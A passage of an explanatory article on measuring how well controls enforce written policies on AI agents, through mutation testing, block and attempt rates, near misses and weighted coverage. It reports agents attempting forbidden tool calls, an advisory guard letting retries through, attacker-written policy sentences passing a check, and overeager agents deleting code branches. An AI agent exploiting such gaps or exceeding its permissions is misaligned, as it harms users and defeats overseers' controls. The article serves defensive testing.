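The first two sets had identical coverage, but the smaller one missed 43 mutants that the larger one killed. For the third set, a tool reversed one rule at a time and searched for a request that the original and reversed versions would decide differently. The resulting 14 requests did almost as well as 200 random ones, and a manager could check 14 answers against the written policy in a few minutes.

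The percentages are probably too low because Martin and Xie divided by all mutants, including equivalent ones, which their tool couldn't always identify. The results therefore don't show that the tests missed half of the real faults. Comparing the rows is safer, since all three use the same mutants.

Targeted requests helped most on a conference-reviewing policy with 15 rules. Fifty random requests matched none of the rules and killed none of the 82 mutants, while 15 targeted requests killed 79.

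### Breaking an agent's workflow

In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (November 2026), Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied the method to the same ten workflows they had used to measure coverage in May. They cite research on ordinary software in which the mutation score was a useful proxy for detecting real faults, but nobody had tried this kind of mutation on the way agents share work and tools.

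Kahani and Bagherzadeh's fourteen operators remove or redirect handovers between agents, remove or break tools, loosen or tighten restrictions, and remove agents or change their instructions. The operators produced 1,873 mutants. To limit the cost, the researchers tested 1,084 of them, which took 29,601 agent runs with GPT-4.1-mini.

Agents vary from run to run, so a single difference between the original and a mutant proves little. Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore ran each test three times on each version. A test killed a mutant if at least two of the mutant's three runs differed from what the original usually did. They counted differences in three ways:

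- **Structure:** the agents used different tools, handed work to different agents, or met different refusals.
- **Outcome:** an agent refused a task it had completed before, or the other way round, or the steps changed.
- **Safety:** an agent successfully made a call that the original workflow forbids.

Three of the four test suites imitate common practice, and the fourth tests every agent, permitted tool, restriction and handover.

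| Test suite | Structure | Outcome | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's quick check, up to two handovers from the start | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| Task success, with one tool for each agent | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
| Random tenth of the full suite | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| Full suite | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full suite always scores 100%, because the score counts only mutants that some test in that suite kills. For structure, this leaves out 101 of the 1,084 mutants. Some of those are probably equivalent, but others may be real faults that no test detected. The suites also differ greatly in size. For the small airline workflow, the full suite has 13 tests, the task-success suite has five and the random suite has about one, so part of the gap comes from the number of tests rather than the choice of tests.

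The safety column matters most for enforcement. In 177 mutants, the fault let a forbidden call through, and the best ordinary suite missed 78 of them. In the airline workflow, for example, a test about baggage passes whether or not a fault lets the question-answering agent change seats. The full suite also has a test that tries to provoke a seat change.

Faults that block something are much easier to detect than faults that allow something they shouldn't. The developer's suite detected the change in outcome 97% of the time when an operator removed a tool the agent was supposed to use, but 62% of the time when an operator added a tool the agent was not supposed to have. A team that tests only whether its agent completes tasks will therefore notice over-blocking long before it notices a missing restriction.

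Agents also seem to use a tool readily once a developer has allowed it. In 116 of the 126 mutants that moved a forbidden tool to an agent's permitted list, at least one test led the agent to call it. In the May study, the same model attempted only 23 of 248 forbidden calls. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but an agent's good behaviour under a restriction may be a poor guide to its behaviour once the restriction is removed.

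Kahani and Bagherzadeh call the removal of a restriction the hardest fault to detect. The three ordinary suites detected only 19% to 28% of these mutants. In this software, deleting a restriction isn't enough to let an agent use a tool, because the tool must also be on the agent's permitted list. One passage in the paper suggests that deleting a restriction could let a call through, yet none of the 126 mutants of this kind produced a forbidden call. The tests could detect only side effects, such as a different refusal or a different order of steps.

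The 19% to 28% therefore doesn't show how often ordinary tests would miss a dangerous opening. The faults it counts are more like a shop deleting C2 while its payment company still blocks large refunds. The shop would want to know it had lost one of its two barriers, but no large refund would go out. The safety column is a better guide to faults that have consequences.

Deleted instructions were also hard to detect. When an operator removed all of an agent's instructions, the best ordinary test suite detected a changed outcome in 38% of cases. R6 and R8 exist only in the refund agent's prompt, so a careless edit could delete both while all the shop's tests still pass.

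Three repeats don't rule out chance. If an agent departs from its usual behaviour in 30% of runs, at least two of three runs will differ 22% of the time even without a fault. A team that copies this method could compare the original workflow with itself in the same way and count the "kills".

### Faults chosen by the people who built the checker

Mutation testing also works on the tools that check a policy's translation. Habib and colleagues run a verifier that checks the formal permissions their system produces for missing sentences, entries of the wrong type, contradictions, incomplete obligations and duplicates. To see whether it would detect a bad translation, they damaged the translations of four documents in eight ways, including deleting permissions, inventing new ones and turning permissions into prohibitions. They usually made 30 mutants of each document for each type of damage.

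At first the verifier detected 855 of 918 mutants. Of the 63 it missed, 60 were invented permissions, and on two of the four documents it missed every invented permission. The verifier generated its tests from the policy's sentences, and no sentence corresponds to an invented permission, so no test covered it.

Habib and colleagues fixed this with a provenance check, which requires every permission to list the sentence it came from, like the backward links in a traceability matrix. The other two documents already had this check. With it applied to all four, the verifier detected 915 of 918 mutants, or 99.7%. To rule out other explanations, the researchers switched the check off and then on for the same translations, and detection of invented permissions rose from 0% to 100%.

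The verifier missed the last three mutants for a different reason. Each contained a fault in a permission that the verifier had already flagged as wrong, so the second fault produced no new warning. After the researchers corrected the flagged permission, the verifier detected these faults too. Engineers should therefore repair known failures before making mutants.

The 99.7% score is less impressive than it looks because Habib and colleagues had designed each of the eight operators to trigger one of the verifier's own checks. They recognised the problem and based four more operators on mistakes their translation system had made. The resulting mutants kept their source sentences, as real mistakes would, so the provenance check couldn't catch them.

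| Fault based on a real mistake | Detected |
|---|---|
| Confuses a person's role with a record | 119 of 120 |
| Attaches an action to a neighbouring record | 58 of 60 |
| Turns a permission into a statement that one thing belongs to another | 117 of 120 |
| Widens a permission to the parent record | 11 of 120 |

The last fault is serious because it would let a clerk who may edit only one field of a patient's record, such as the email address, edit the whole record, including the password and the security question. The faulty permission has the correct form, lists a real sentence from the policy and contradicts nothing, so it normally passes every check.

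Overall, the verifier detected 305 of these 420 mutants, or 73%. The same verifier can therefore score 99.7% or 73%, depending on where the faults came from. Neither figure accounts for how often each fault occurs. The translation system made only seven mistakes in 714 sentences, and one was of a kind the verifier usually misses.

Habib and colleagues then added a check that flags a permission on a whole record if the source sentence names only part of it. It caught 114 of the 120 widened permissions (95%) and also flagged 2% to 5% of the correct ones for a person to review. This is promising, but they wrote the check with these mutants in mind, so the 95% has the same weakness as the original 99.7%.

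The provenance check accepts any permission that has a source sentence, even if an attacker wrote that sentence. The researchers added 24 malicious sentences to one document, as an attacker with access to the policy might. The system turned 16 of them into the permission the attacker wanted, and all 16 pass the check.

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a checker that examines the records of what an agent had authority to do. The checker rejected all 2,692 mutants that Zhu and Wang made. In 1,631 of these, they recalculated the record's checksums after changing it, so that the checker couldn't detect the change from a broken checksum alone. But they also chose the faults and designed the rules for detecting them. They treat the result as a test of their implementation and base their safety claim on a mathematical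 proof and its assumptions.

The shop can reduce this problem by taking some of its mutants from past incidents and from the version history of the controls, which records mistakes that engineers have made and corrected. A colleague who has never read the tests could also write a few.

### Aiming at a particular kind of fault

General operators produce many mutants that nobody cares about. Meta took a narrower approach in a system called ACH, short for Automated Compliance Hardener. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe its use on privacy faults in apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram. It works in four steps:

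1. A language model reads about a past privacy fault and writes a version of some existing code with a similar fault.
2. The system keeps this mutant only if it compiles and passes all the current tests.
3. The model judges whether the mutant is equivalent to the original.
4. If it seems not to be, the model writes a new test, which must pass on the original and fail on the mutant.

Engineers review the tests without having to look at the mutants. From 10,795 pieces of code, ACH produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and survived. It classified 4,660 of them as real faults and generated 571 tests. Of those tests, 277 covered no new lines of code, so a team that kept only tests that added coverage would have discarded almost half.

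In two review sessions, engineers accepted 73% of the tests but thought only 36% were related to privacy. They accepted many of the others because these tested edge cases or added coverage. A model asked for a privacy fault may therefore produce something else, so the shop would have to check that a mutant "about R5" really discloses somebody's data.

Foster and colleagues examined 381 of the surviving mutants by hand and found that 137, or 36%, were equivalent. In 93 cases, the model had added only a comment, such as a note that it was introducing a bug. These comments often misled the model that judged equivalence. It identified only 47% of the equivalent mutants. Of the mutants it set aside as equivalent or uncertain, 79% were equivalent.

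A simple program that deleted comments and removed exact copies raised these figures to 96% and 95%. Foster and colleagues don't credit the model with much skill at this task, because most of the remaining cases were obvious. For a rule as short as C2, it would be even easier to compare the original and the mutant on every relevant combination of amount and approval.

Kiele and colleagues went further and showed models the tests they had to evade. They used two collections of small Python problems. Each problem had a correct solution, a few basic tests and a much larger hidden set of tests. Five models had to write subtle bugs that would pass the basic tests, and the hidden tests then checked whether each bug was a real fault.

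| How the mutants were made | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees the tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| Model doesn't see the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Traditional operators | 4.4% | 5.7% |

The percentages are the share of mutants that passed the basic tests but failed a hidden one. Showing the model the tests clearly helps find gaps, but the resulting mutants are a poor basis for a mutation score, because even strong tests would score badly against mutants written to get past them. The shop could use these mutants to improve its tests, and could calculate the score from a separate set made without looking at the tests.

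Researchers have also made mutants of prompts, which would be the only way to apply the method to R6 and R8. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), a coding agent writes faulty versions of another agent's prompt, with mistakes a careless developer might make. Removing an instruction doesn't always change what an agent does, so a separate probe first checks that each fault had an effect. In 87% of cases it did, and the others don't count towards the score. Excluding them is sensible for measuring tests, but they are still worth examining. If the refund agent stays polite after somebody deletes R8 from its prompt, the politeness comes from the model and may disappear when the model is replaced.

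*AgentAssay* (2026) also makes mutants by changing the agent's tools, model or context, one at a time. Its prompt operators include harmless changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym. The agent should behave the same after these changes, so tests that fail because of them are too sensitive. Mutating a prompt measures only tests of compliance, not tests of enforcement.

### Ten mutants of the refund controls

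Suppose the shop now has the 12 test cases that its controls need for MC/DC, as well as its daily attempt at an unapproved $201 refund. An engineer makes ten mutants.

| Control | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Ignores whether the customer is verified | Killed |
| C1 | Ignores whether the customer owns the order | Killed |
| C2 | Never refuses a refund | Killed |
| C2 | Raises the limit to $250 | Killed |
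| C2 | Changes "above $200" to "$200 or more" | Survives |
| C3 | Changes 30 days to 300 | Killed |
| C3 | Counts from the day the customer asked for a return | Survives |
| C4 | Refuses first refunds and allows later ones | Killed |
| C4 | Changes "1 or more" to "more than 0" | Equivalent |
| C5 | Stops searching for postal addresses | Survives |

The tests kill six of the nine non-equivalent mutants, for a score of 67%. The MC/DC tests miss the mutant with the $250 limit, and only the daily $201 refund test kills it. Without that daily test, the score would be 56%.

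The tests also kill C4's reversed mutant, but only because they set the refund counter by hand. Killing more mutants of C4 this way would not reveal that the live counter never changes.

Two of the survivors are easy to catch. One needs a test in which an unapproved refund of exactly $200 must go through, and the other needs a test in which a chat reply contains another customer's address.

C3 reads a field called "status date", which everyone at the shop takes to be the delivery date. The surviving mutant of C3 gives the same answers as the original because, in every existing test order, the customer asks for a return on the day of delivery. To tell them apart, the engineer creates an order that arrived 45 days ago, with a return request from 5 days ago. Under R3, the agent must not refund this order.

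The mutant pays the refund, as the engineer expected, but so does the original. The "status date" is the date of the last update to the order's record, and the return request had updated that record. Customers can therefore restart the 30 days by asking for a return, or perhaps by correcting their phone number. C3 had passed every earlier test because none of the test orders had been updated since delivery.

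The new test hasn't killed the mutant yet, because it fails on both the original code and the mutant. It will once the engineer makes C3 read the real delivery date. ACH would have discarded this test, since it keeps only tests that pass on the original code, and its prompts describe that code as correct. That suits Meta's purpose of preventing new faults in code that already works. The shop doesn't know yet whether its controls work, so when a new test fails on the original code, somebody should compare the result with the written policy before deleting the test.

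## Separating what the control blocks from what the model avoids

The tests described so far send engineer-written requests to the shop's controls. Once the agent is serving customers, most of the evidence will come from its ordinary work. A month without violations doesn't show whether the control blocked them or the model avoided them. The agent may also have skipped a check that the policy requires and been lucky with the outcome.

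### Three rates

The attempt rate is the share of runs in which the agent attempts a forbidden action. The block rate is the share of those attempts that the control stops. The over-blocking rate is the share of permitted actions that it stops. If the agent makes at most one attempt per run, then:

violation rate = attempt rate × (1 − block rate)

Suppose 1,000 customers ask each of two versions of the refund agent for a late refund.

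| | Refunds attempted | Blocked | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Version B | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Both versions have a violation rate of 1%. Version A's control blocks 95% of attempts, while version B's blocks none. If the shop used version A's model with version B's control, it would issue about 200 late refunds.

Missing log entries and retries can both distort the count of attempts. Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, which turns a written policy into code checks. ToolGuard left blocked calls in the record of each run, but PolicyGuard removed them, so the recorded attempts weren't comparable. If the shop's log dropped blocked calls, its block rate would appear to be zero. Retries inflate the count. An agent that tries the same late refund five times makes five attempts at one refund, so it is safer to count runs with at least one attempt.

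Measuring over-blocking needs a similar rule. When Zheng and colleagues scored ActPlane, they counted a false alarm only if the control had intervened, not if the model chose a different harmless approach by itself.

An agent may attempt a prohibited action even when the customer is honest. Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour includes attempts to change the structure of a production database and the deletion of remote code branches after an agent misread an instruction. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeager models.

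### Switching the control off

The most direct way to measure the attempt rate is to switch the control off and run the same tasks on a copy of the shop's systems, so that no real money leaves. An engineer can also leave the control connected but have it only record what it would have blocked.

Hong and colleagues did this in the third part of their study, with the full policy in every agent's prompt. Some of their checks needed information that the original tools didn't ask for, such as the user's ID when cancelling a ticket. Adding a field to a tool might have changed the agent's behaviour, so they paused the run, rewound it to just before the call, and had the model make the call again with the extra field. They then resumed the run with the original call. If the model didn't repeat its call after several tries, they labelled the result "unknown".

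| Test | Runs with a violation, checks only recording | Task success, checks off | Task success, checks blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The first column of figures shows attempt rates. No check was blocking anything, so the fall from 52% to 20% on the airline tasks came from the change of model. Another 10% of the GPT-5 runs were "unknown", so GPT-5's true rate could be as high as 30%. A company that changed models in the same month it installed a control might have credited the control with the whole improvement.

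In every row, task success was higher when the checks were blocking, but chance could explain the two airline differences. A refusal often doesn't end the task. OpenAI reports that in its internal use of Codex, its coding agent, Codex finds an acceptable solution in more than half of the cases where an automatic reviewer refuses an action.

We can't determine the block rate from this study because the checks also define what counts as a violation. The in-car benchmark's own score for following the policy, which relies partly on a model acting as judge, rose from 0.83 to 0.97. This is better evidence because it doesn't depend only on the researchers' own checks.

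*NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, reports how many changes to stored data the agent made per run, to test whether violations fell only because the agent did less. On retail tasks, violations fell from 188 to 40 over 456 runs, while changes fell only from 1.34 to 1.28 per run. On airline tasks, changes fell from 1.41 to 0.46 per run. Over-blocking probably doesn't explain this larger drop, because two-thirds of the original changes were violations, which leaves about 0.47 permitted changes per run, and the agent also completed more tasks with the checks on.

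Tests with and without a control have to use the same measure. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested agents in a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. The first version blocked forbidden transfers and the second let them through. On tasks that involved arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases in the first version and completed one in 41% in the second. Blocking can hide persistent attempts, as Yu and colleagues conclude, but it can't explain this gap, because the second version blocked nothing. The model may have behaved differently between versions, or some transfers in the second may have failed for other reasons. Counting attempts in both versions would have made the comparison clearer.

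In the same study, Llama 3.1 never recommended a violation when it could only reply in text. With tools, it attempted or completed a violation in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on the type of task. The model is old, but the result is a good reason not to estimate an agent's attempt rate by asking it what it would do.

### An agent that has not seen the policy

A careful model may attempt very few violations for the control to block, even in a test designed to provoke them. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by collecting actions from an agent that doesn't know the policy.

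One model writes a customer's request that should lead to either a forbidden or a permitted action, such as a transfer above or below a limit. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, sees the request and the tools but not the policy, and proposes tool calls. The researchers run those calls in a resettable simulation and label them as compliant or violating, and people review the labels. Every violating case uses a tool that the policy permits, so a control can't do well just by blocking certain tools.

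The main test has 535 violating episodes and 535 permitted ones. Each control, called a guard, checks the same saved calls, so differences between the guards' results can't come from the agent.

| System | Violating episodes let through | Permitted episodes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy, no guard | 98.5% | 0% |
| Agent with the policy, no guard | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as guard | 10.5% | 5.2% |
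| Phi-4 as guard | 15.0% | 28.4% |
| Guard trained on generated examples | 8.2% | 7.5% |

The 98.5% is close to 100% by design, because the researchers built the violating episodes from calls that an agent without the policy had made, so it doesn't estimate how often such an agent would break rules in ordinary use. The second row measures how well the model itself avoids violations. On a second test with less familiar scenarios, the agent with the policy let through 13.2% of violating episodes and refused 9.2% of permitted ones.

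Because the agent doesn't avoid violations on its own, the guards' failures directly measure how much they miss. Training reduced the last guard's misses from 19.6% to 8.2%, but its over-blocking rose from 3.6% to 7.5%. Shang and colleagues didn't compare the guards with complete code checks, which they say an organisation can use directly when it has them. For a rule like R2, code should do better than any of these guards.

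If the agent with the policy misses 14.8% of violations and the trained guard misses 8.2%, the two together would let through about 1.2% only if their mistakes were independent. The same cases are probably difficult for both models, so the shop would have to test them together to measure the combined rate.

### Sending violations straight to the control

The third method leaves out the agent altogether. An engineer writes forbidden calls and sends them to the control.

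R1 shows why this can be necessary. Suppose the shop reviews 200 ordinary runs and finds that the agent never attempted to refund anyone except the verified account owner. C1 never had a wrongful refund to block, so the 200 runs are no evidence that it can block one. Similarly, two rules in *SOCpilot* (2026), a test of models that help respond to security incidents, never came into play in the official evaluation of 200 incidents.

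The 200 runs do provide some evidence about over-blocking. If they included 150 permitted refunds and C1 refused 3 of them, its over-blocking rate was 2%.

The engineer next sends 60 wrongful refund calls to C1, which blocks them all. If C1 fails to block a share p of such calls, the chance that it blocks all n calls in a random sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n calls without a failure, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n (the "rule of three"). For 60 calls, that limit is about 5%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 calls without a failure.

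*Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and medical researchers use it when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends first asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied, and for how long. For C1, the engineer should confirm in the payment records that no money moved, because a "refused" message in the log doesn't prove it.

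The variety of the calls matters as much as their number. C1 is deterministic, so sending it the same call 60 times reveals no more than sending it once. The engineer should draw the calls from a wide range of cases, such as unverified customers, verified customers asking about a relative's order, and people who received the goods as a gift. The shop pays refunds through two tools, and if 30 of the calls went through each, the limit for either tool alone is about 10%.

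The 5% limit applies only to calls like those in the sample, and someone trying to cheat the shop will look for different ones. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) give an example in *POLICYGUIDE*. Their system uses a second model to track which steps of a procedure the agent has completed and tell it what to do next. If the agent tries to change data too early, the software intercepts the call and the second model gives the agent corrected instructions. The software then stops intercepting most calls until the customer's next message, so that the agent can recover.

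Kang and colleagues replayed 13 saved situations and forced the agent to ignore those instructions. PolicyGuide intercepted every initial forbidden call but let through every immediate retry, including all 130 in a test with ten retries per situation. An engineer who sent only one forbidden call after each customer message would have measured a block rate of 100%. The researchers describe PolicyGuide as advisory, so letting retries through isn't a hidden fault. Scripted tests of any control should still include retries.

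### The right outcome without the required check

Suppose a customer tells an airline's agent that they booked this morning and want to cancel. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours, so the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. If the customer was telling the truth, the database ends up correct and an ordinary test passes, even though the agent would have done the same for a customer who was lying. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) calls this a near miss.

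Their method finds near misses by replaying the code that ToolGuard generated from the policy. For each call that changed data in a successful run, it works out which facts the code would have looked up first. It then searches the earlier part of the run for that lookup or another that would have returned the same information. If it finds neither, the call was a near miss.

Across six models, 8% to 17% of the runs that changed data contained a near miss. As a share of all runs, the range was only 4% to 8.5%, because many runs changed nothing and so couldn't contain one. Models with fewer outright violations didn't consistently have fewer near misses. The measured rate also depends on the quality of the search code. In about 400 runs that a researcher had labelled by hand, 7% contained a near miss. Code written by one model reproduced those labels exactly, while code written by another model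 gave a rate of 17% to 20%.

Kang and colleagues used a similar measure for PolicyGuide, but counted calls instead of runs. All the agents in the table used GPT 5.4.

| | No control | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline: calls without a required lookup | 25.4% | 32.5% | 15.6% |
| Retail: calls without a required lookup | 47.6% | 47.3% | 34.7% |
| Telecom: right outcome | 49% | 55% | 89% |
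| Telecom: right outcome and every required step | 17.5% | 13.1% | 56.2% |

The first two rows cover only calls that changed data in successful runs. On the telecom tasks, the same measure gave 0% for all three systems, but only because it couldn't represent evidence from the conversation or the order of steps on the customer's phone. Two of the researchers therefore listed the required steps separately, compared their lists, and checked the runs against the result.

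PolicyGuard checks a call only when the agent is about to change data. In telecom, more runs reached the right outcome with PolicyGuard than with no control, but fewer completed every required step. Even with PolicyGuide, 52 of the 142 successful runs skipped a step or did one out of order.

This matters less when a control repeats the check. If the refund agent never looks up who owns an order, C1 still does, and it blocks a dishonest customer's refund. If a requirement has no control, a near miss is an early sign of a violation that the shop would otherwise discover only when somebody lied.

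### The cost in permitted actions

Microsoft ran a second experiment with its bank-support agent on coercive requests, in which users claimed unverified authority and pressured the agent to comply. Microsoft compared the original agent, a version with a stricter prompt and a version with a classifier on the same 120 test cases.

The test detected no violations with either the stricter prompt or the classifier, so the two look equally good on violations alone. But the agent with the stricter prompt mishandled 47% of the permitted cases, for example by refusing a properly authorised request, compared with 27% for the agent with the classifier.

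The original agent had also mishandled 27% of permitted cases, so the classifier doesn't seem to have added any over-blocking. Subtracting the original rate is useful whenever a control is added to a cautious model, though equal totals don't prove that the agent mishandled the same cases both times. If half of the 120 cases were forbidden requests, zero violations would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to 5%.

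The rate of over-blocking also depends heavily on whether it is measured per call or per run. Shang and colleagues tested their trained guard on recordings from another benchmark, and it blocked at least one call in 67% of the runs that broke no rules. There were only 18 such runs, so this figure is very uncertain. The runs averaged about 15 calls, so a guard that wrongly blocked 7% of calls would produce about the same result if its mistakes were independent. The per-run rate is probably more relevant to customers, since one wrong refusal can prevent the agent from finishing the task.

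### Whether good model behaviour should count

Suppose the agent follows R8 in 198 of 200 runs, with only a prompt to make it courteous. The shop has to decide whether to count R8 as covered.

The argument for counting violations the model avoids on its own is that customers care about what happens to them, whichever part of the system is responsible. A better model prevents violations, as the fall from 52% to 20% showed, and a measure that ignored this would give the shop no reason to choose one. For requirements such as R8, which code can't check, the model's behaviour may be most of the protection available. The distinction between controls and the model is also unclear, because some controls are themselves models. It seems odd to credit a guard that misses 8% of violations but not an agent that avoids 85% of them unaided.

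The argument against counting good behaviour is that an attempt rate applies only to one model, one prompt and one set of customers. In *SOCpilot*, adding the same policy text to the prompt slightly reduced GPT-5.2's violations and greatly increased Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Hong and colleagues argue that a business that can't tolerate a single serious incident needs to know which actions it can rule out, and it can't learn that from an agent's usual behaviour. Counting good behaviour could also hide a silent gap. While no control checked large store credits, R2 would have looked covered for as long as the model happened to keep its credits small.

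The objection about guards is fair, but an engineer can send a separate guard any forbidden call, including ones the agent would never propose, and the guard stays in place when the shop changes the agent's model. I would therefore leave the model's avoidance of forbidden calls out of any figure for how much of the policy the controls enforce. I would publish the attempt rate beside that figure, with the model's name and the date.

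An estimate of the shop's likely losses should use both the attempt rate and the control's failure rate. For R1, the rule of three puts the attempt rate below 1.5% (3/200) and C1's failure rate below 5%. Multiplying them gives at most about one wrongful refund in 1,300 runs. The confidence that both limits hold is somewhat lower than 95%. The calculation also assumes that real attempts resemble the engineer's 60 calls, and the 1.5% limit would no longer apply if a fraud ring discovered the shop.

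## Turning the results into a coverage figure

The tests showed that controls fully enforce one of the shop's eight requirements, not five as the shop had believed. C1 enforces R1 on both payment tools. C2 and C5 only partly enforce R2 and R5, because store credit doesn't go through C2 and C5 reads only the chat. The controls for R3 and R4 don't work, because C3 counts from the wrong date and C4 reads a counter that no system updates. R6, R7 and R8 have no control.

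A manager who wants a single number can calculate a weighted average:

coverage = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of requirement i, and eᵢ is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which controls enforce it. Suppose the managers give R1 to R8 weights of 10, 8, 3, 5, 10, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 40. The same facts then produce at least five coverage figures.

| What counts | Calculation | Coverage | Question it answers |
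|---|---|---|---|
| A link to a control | 5/8 | 62.5% | How many requirements has somebody assigned to a control? |
| A link, weighted | 36/40 | 90% | How much of what matters has an assigned control? |
| Full enforcement | 1/8 | 12.5% | How many requirements hold on every route, whatever the agent attempts? |
| Full enforcement, weighted | 10/40 | 25% | How much of what matters can the shop rely on its controls for? |
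| Weighted, with half credit for partial enforcement | 19/40 | 47.5% | Roughly how far has the work of building controls got? |

The 90% figure is the highest but the least useful, because it includes R3 and R4, whose controls don't work. It is higher than the 62.5% only because the three requirements without links have the smallest weights.

The 47.5% depends on the arbitrary choice to give partial enforcement half credit. If partial enforcement earns a credit of d, the figure is (10 + 18d)/40, which ranges from 25% at d = 0 to 70% at d = 1. Half credit is easier to defend for R5 than for R2, because C5 prevents an accidental leak in the chat even if emails have no control. Under R2, a customer who can't get a $5,000 refund can ask for $5,000 in store credit instead, so a control on only one of the two tools may do very little to enforce the rule.

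### Where the weights come from

Managers usually have several things in mind when they call a requirement important. One is severity, the harm one violation does. Another is exposure, which is how often the agent has an opportunity to commit a violation. Reversibility also matters, because the shop can cancel an unspent store credit but can't take back a home address once the agent has disclosed it. Finally, the law may require some things, such as protecting personal data, whatever the managers think of them.

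These considerations can conflict. One late refund does little harm, but R3 applies to every refund the agent pays. Legal duties are poorly suited to weighting, because the shop can't make up for breaking the law by being courteous. They work better as conditions the agent must meet before the shop uses it.

Exposure should count opportunities, such as refund requests, and not the agent's own attempts. Otherwise a well-behaved model would reduce a requirement's weight.

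Weighting some items more heavily than others is reasonable in itself. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) describes Productive Coverage, a method that Ivankovic and colleagues introduced because ordinary code coverage treats every test goal as equally important. In trials with four programming languages, the method measurably improved the quality of developers' tests. This result supports using priorities to decide what to test next, which is easier than calculating a coverage figure for a whole policy.

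Many organisations calculate weights by scoring severity and frequency from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two scores. Suppose R5 scores 5 for severity and 1 for frequency, while R3 scores 2 and 3. R3 then gets the larger weight, 6 against 5. But the scores only rank the levels of severity and frequency, so the labels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would be just as valid as 1 to 5. With those labels, R5 gets the larger weight, 16 against 8.

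Scores also don't reflect differences within a band. Suppose a severity of 3 means a loss of $100 to $1,000 per violation, and frequencies of 2 and 3 mean 1 to 10 and 10 to 100 violations a year. Nine violations a year that cost $900 each total $8,100 and score 6 (3 × 2), while eleven that cost $110 each total only $1,210 but score 9 (3 × 3).

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this kind of reversal risk inversion. Its example, taken from Cox's critique of risk matrices, is a US military standard that misranks two environmental hazards. Cox also showed that such ratings can be worse than random when more frequent problems tend to be less severe, which is probably true of the refund policy. For R2 to R4, the shop could estimate the yearly loss in dollars instead of using scores, though losses from R5 and R8 are harder to estimate that way.

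### When minor requirements offset a grave one

Even carefully chosen weights let a gain in one place cancel a loss in another. Suppose C1 stops working just as the shop finishes its controls for R2 and R6. Weighted full enforcement stays at 25%, because the weight gained (8 + 2) equals the weight lost (10), even though strangers can now claim other people's refunds.

The weights make R2 and R6 together worth as much as R1, so anyone who takes the weights literally should accept a trade between R1 and the other two. If the managers would never agree to that trade, the weights don't reflect their views, and a weighted average is the wrong way to combine the results.

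The simplest alternative is a separate figure for each class of severity.

| Class | Requirements | Linked | Fully enforced | Partly enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave | R1, R2, R5 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Moderate | R3, R4 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | R6, R7, R8 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 |

The shop can also set a minimum for each class. For example, it could refuse to run the agent until controls enforce every grave requirement on every route. The agent would fail that test today, and work on R6 to R8 would not change the result. The managers still have to decide which class each requirement belongs in. Some would call R4 grave, because a fraud ring could exploit double refunds, and a team struggling to meet the minimum for grave requirements has a reason to call R2 moderate.

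In aviation, the amount of testing also depends on severity. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, note that DO-178B requires tests that satisfy MC/DC for the most critical software. Its successor, DO-178C, keeps that rule. At the next level down, tests must produce both outcomes of every decision. Below that, they only have to run every statement, and the lowest levels have no coverage requirement. The shop could similarly require MC/DC, mutation testing and several hundred forbidden calls for R1, but only a monthly sample of chats for R8.

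Grouping by severity can also reveal a weakness that an overall rate doesn't show. Habib and colleagues reported that their verifier for translated access policies detected 99.7% of 918 deliberate faults. They then regrouped these faults, along with 420 others based on real mistakes, according to the effect each would have.

| Effect of the fault | Detected |
|---|---|
| Fails open, with a structural flaw, such as a permission that comes from no sentence in the policy | 438 of 438 (100%) |
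| Fails open, but looks plausible, such as a permission on a whole record instead of one field | 69 of 183 (37.7%) |
| Fails closed | 593 of 597 (99.3%) |
| Adds a harmless duplicate | 120 of 120 (100%) |

The rows total 1,220 of 1,338, or 91%. A reader who saw only that rate would probably not guess that the verifier misses most of the plausible faults that grant too much access.

The 37.7% is also an average across types of fault. One type, the permission widened to a whole record, accounts for 109 of the 114 misses in its row. The verifier detected 58 of the 63 other faults in that row, so the percentage would have been much higher if the researchers had introduced fewer widened permissions. Within a grave class, listing the failures is therefore safer than averaging them.

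### Figures that depend on a reading

The shop still hasn't decided whether "What will you do about this?" counts as asking for compensation under R6. This doesn't currently affect enforcement, because R6 has no control on either reading, but it does affect compliance. In the earlier example with 50 offers, 25 complied on the strict reading and 35 on the lenient one, so the compliance rate is between 50% and 70%.

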